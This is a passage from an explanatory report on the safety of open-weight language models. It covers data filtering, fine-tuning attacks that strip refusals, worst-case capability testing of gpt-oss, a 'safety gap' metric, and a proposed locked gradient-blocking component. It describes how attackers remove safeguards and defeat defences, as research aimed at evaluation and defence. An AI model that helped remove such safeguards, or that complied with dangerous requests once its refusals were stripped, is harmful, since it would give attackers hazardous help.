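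Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing time. The public datasets and tests in their experiments cost more than $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

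A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing subjects. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with such passages defeated every defence the researchers tried. In some of these cases the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could also read it. The danger is greater when the passages are easy to find but hard to understand.

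The method works for specific knowledge but does little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic and generally harmful text did not consistently make models harder to corrupt. They suspect that a fact about a virus comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses could still write a convincing scam email once its refusals were gone.

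It is also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. This is weak evidence against filtering, since halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it, and a large model may need only a few good documents to learn a fact.

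Hacking skill may be harder still to filter out. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attacking and defending computers as an open problem for filtering. A model that writes and debugs software well might also work out much of the missing material by itself.

### Measuring what remains without refusals

A low attack success rate (ASR) is poor evidence for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because it reflects refusals that a hostile downloader will remove. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the refusals and measured what the model could do without them.

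In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost nothing, while keeping its other abilities intact. They then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking.

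One of the biology tests consists of open questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have learned that its refusals worked, but not how well it could answer without them.

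In the hacking tests, by contrast, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and the extra training made little difference. On simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. At least in August 2025, the protection here came from the model's limited ability, which refusal scores don't measure.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was no better than o3 at hacking. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

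This suits the hostile case much better than a refusal score does, because it tests the stripped model that a hostile downloader would end up with. If that model is too capable, the developer can keep the weights private, which doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

However, Wallace and colleagues say that their training data were fairly small and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they estimated. They also didn't retrain the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger step forward than it was. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually add up to a serious risk.

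The weights will also stay in circulation while training methods, data and tools improve, so a worst case from 2025 may not be the worst case in 2027. OpenAI could repeat the test, but it couldn't undo the release if the result were bad.

#### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues offer a simpler version of the same idea that any developer can run. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability, $E$, by multiplying its accuracy $a$ on questions related to dangerous knowledge by its rate of compliance $c$ with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

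$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{gap} = E_{\text{without safeguards}} - E_{\text{released}}$$

Among Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

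If we use 5% and 95% as round figures for every size, the smallest model has an $E$ of about 0.03 with its refusals intact and the largest about 0.04, so they look almost equally safe. Without refusals, the values are 0.52 and 0.81. The increase from removing refusals is therefore about 0.5 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, and testing only the released models would miss nearly all of that difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

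A model that knows nothing can still have an $E$ well above zero. By guessing, it would get 25% of the four-option questions right, and if it complied with 95% of requests, its $E$ would be 0.24. Subtracting the share expected from guessing would help. The questions are also harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so $E$ is more useful for comparing models than for judging whether any one of them could help someone build a weapon.

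### Keeping part of the model out of the holder's hands

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Immunity* that once a model is released, its developer can't rely on users to carry out a repair. They propose a partly protected release, in which most of the published weights remain open to training but a small component that matters for safety stays locked.

The component sits after the model's last layer and acts during fine-tuning. For a training example with internal state $h$, it calculates

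$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The developer builds the fixed matrix $W$ from known harmful examples so that $hW$ is close to zero for them. If $r(h)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the component blocks the gradient, and the layers before it learn nothing from that example. A second part cancels the component's effect on the model's replies, so the model behaves normally in use.

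Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's ASR on one test set from 1% to 74% without the component, but the ASR stayed at 1% with it. Huang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset, and with the component in place, the attack did not change the ASR in any of them.

The setup nearly guarantees that perfect record. The researchers chose a threshold that blocked every harmful example in the developer's collection, and the attacker's examples came from the same collection. If the component blocks everything the attacker uses, training can't change the model, so its ASR can't rise. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who uses different data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enough training on harmful examples outside the protected region can break the safeguard.

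Their threat model also assumes that the attacker:

- doesn't delete, bypass, replace or retrain the locked component;
- uses ordinary fine-tuning on a small budget, such as one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples.

Partly protected release depends mostly on the first assumption. Someone who has the whole model on their own computer could normally remove a component they dislike. Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer might encrypt the component or fuse it with neighbouring parts of the model, but they don't provide a finished way to lock it. Until somebody builds such a lock and lets skilled attackers try to remove the component, partly protected release remains an unproven proposal.

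The hospital would gain little from the component, because harmless training data should pass through it and could still cause benign drift. The component might also block data the hospital needs. On the hardest dataset, the threshold that blocked all the harmful examples also blocked 31% of the safe ones for Llama and 21% for Qwen. If it blocked the hospital's conversations about overdoses or self-harm, the model wouldn't learn from them.

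### Companies that host other people's versions

Some people who want harmful answers can't run a large model themselves. Many people use open models through a hosting company, often in versions that somebody else has fine-tuned. Like any defender who receives an untrusted model, the company can repair its copy before offering it, test the result, and repeat the repair whenever the uploader sends a new version. Its users can type prompts, but they can't skip or undo the repair unless the company also lets them retrain the model or download the unrepaired weights.

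So if the hospital published its model without noticing the drift, a careful host could protect its own users by repairing the model. The same repair would work on a version whose uploader had removed the refusals on purpose, though the host would have to tell its users that it had changed the model. A user who didn't like the refusals could still look for a host that skips the repair, or download the uploader's file and find a computer to run it on.
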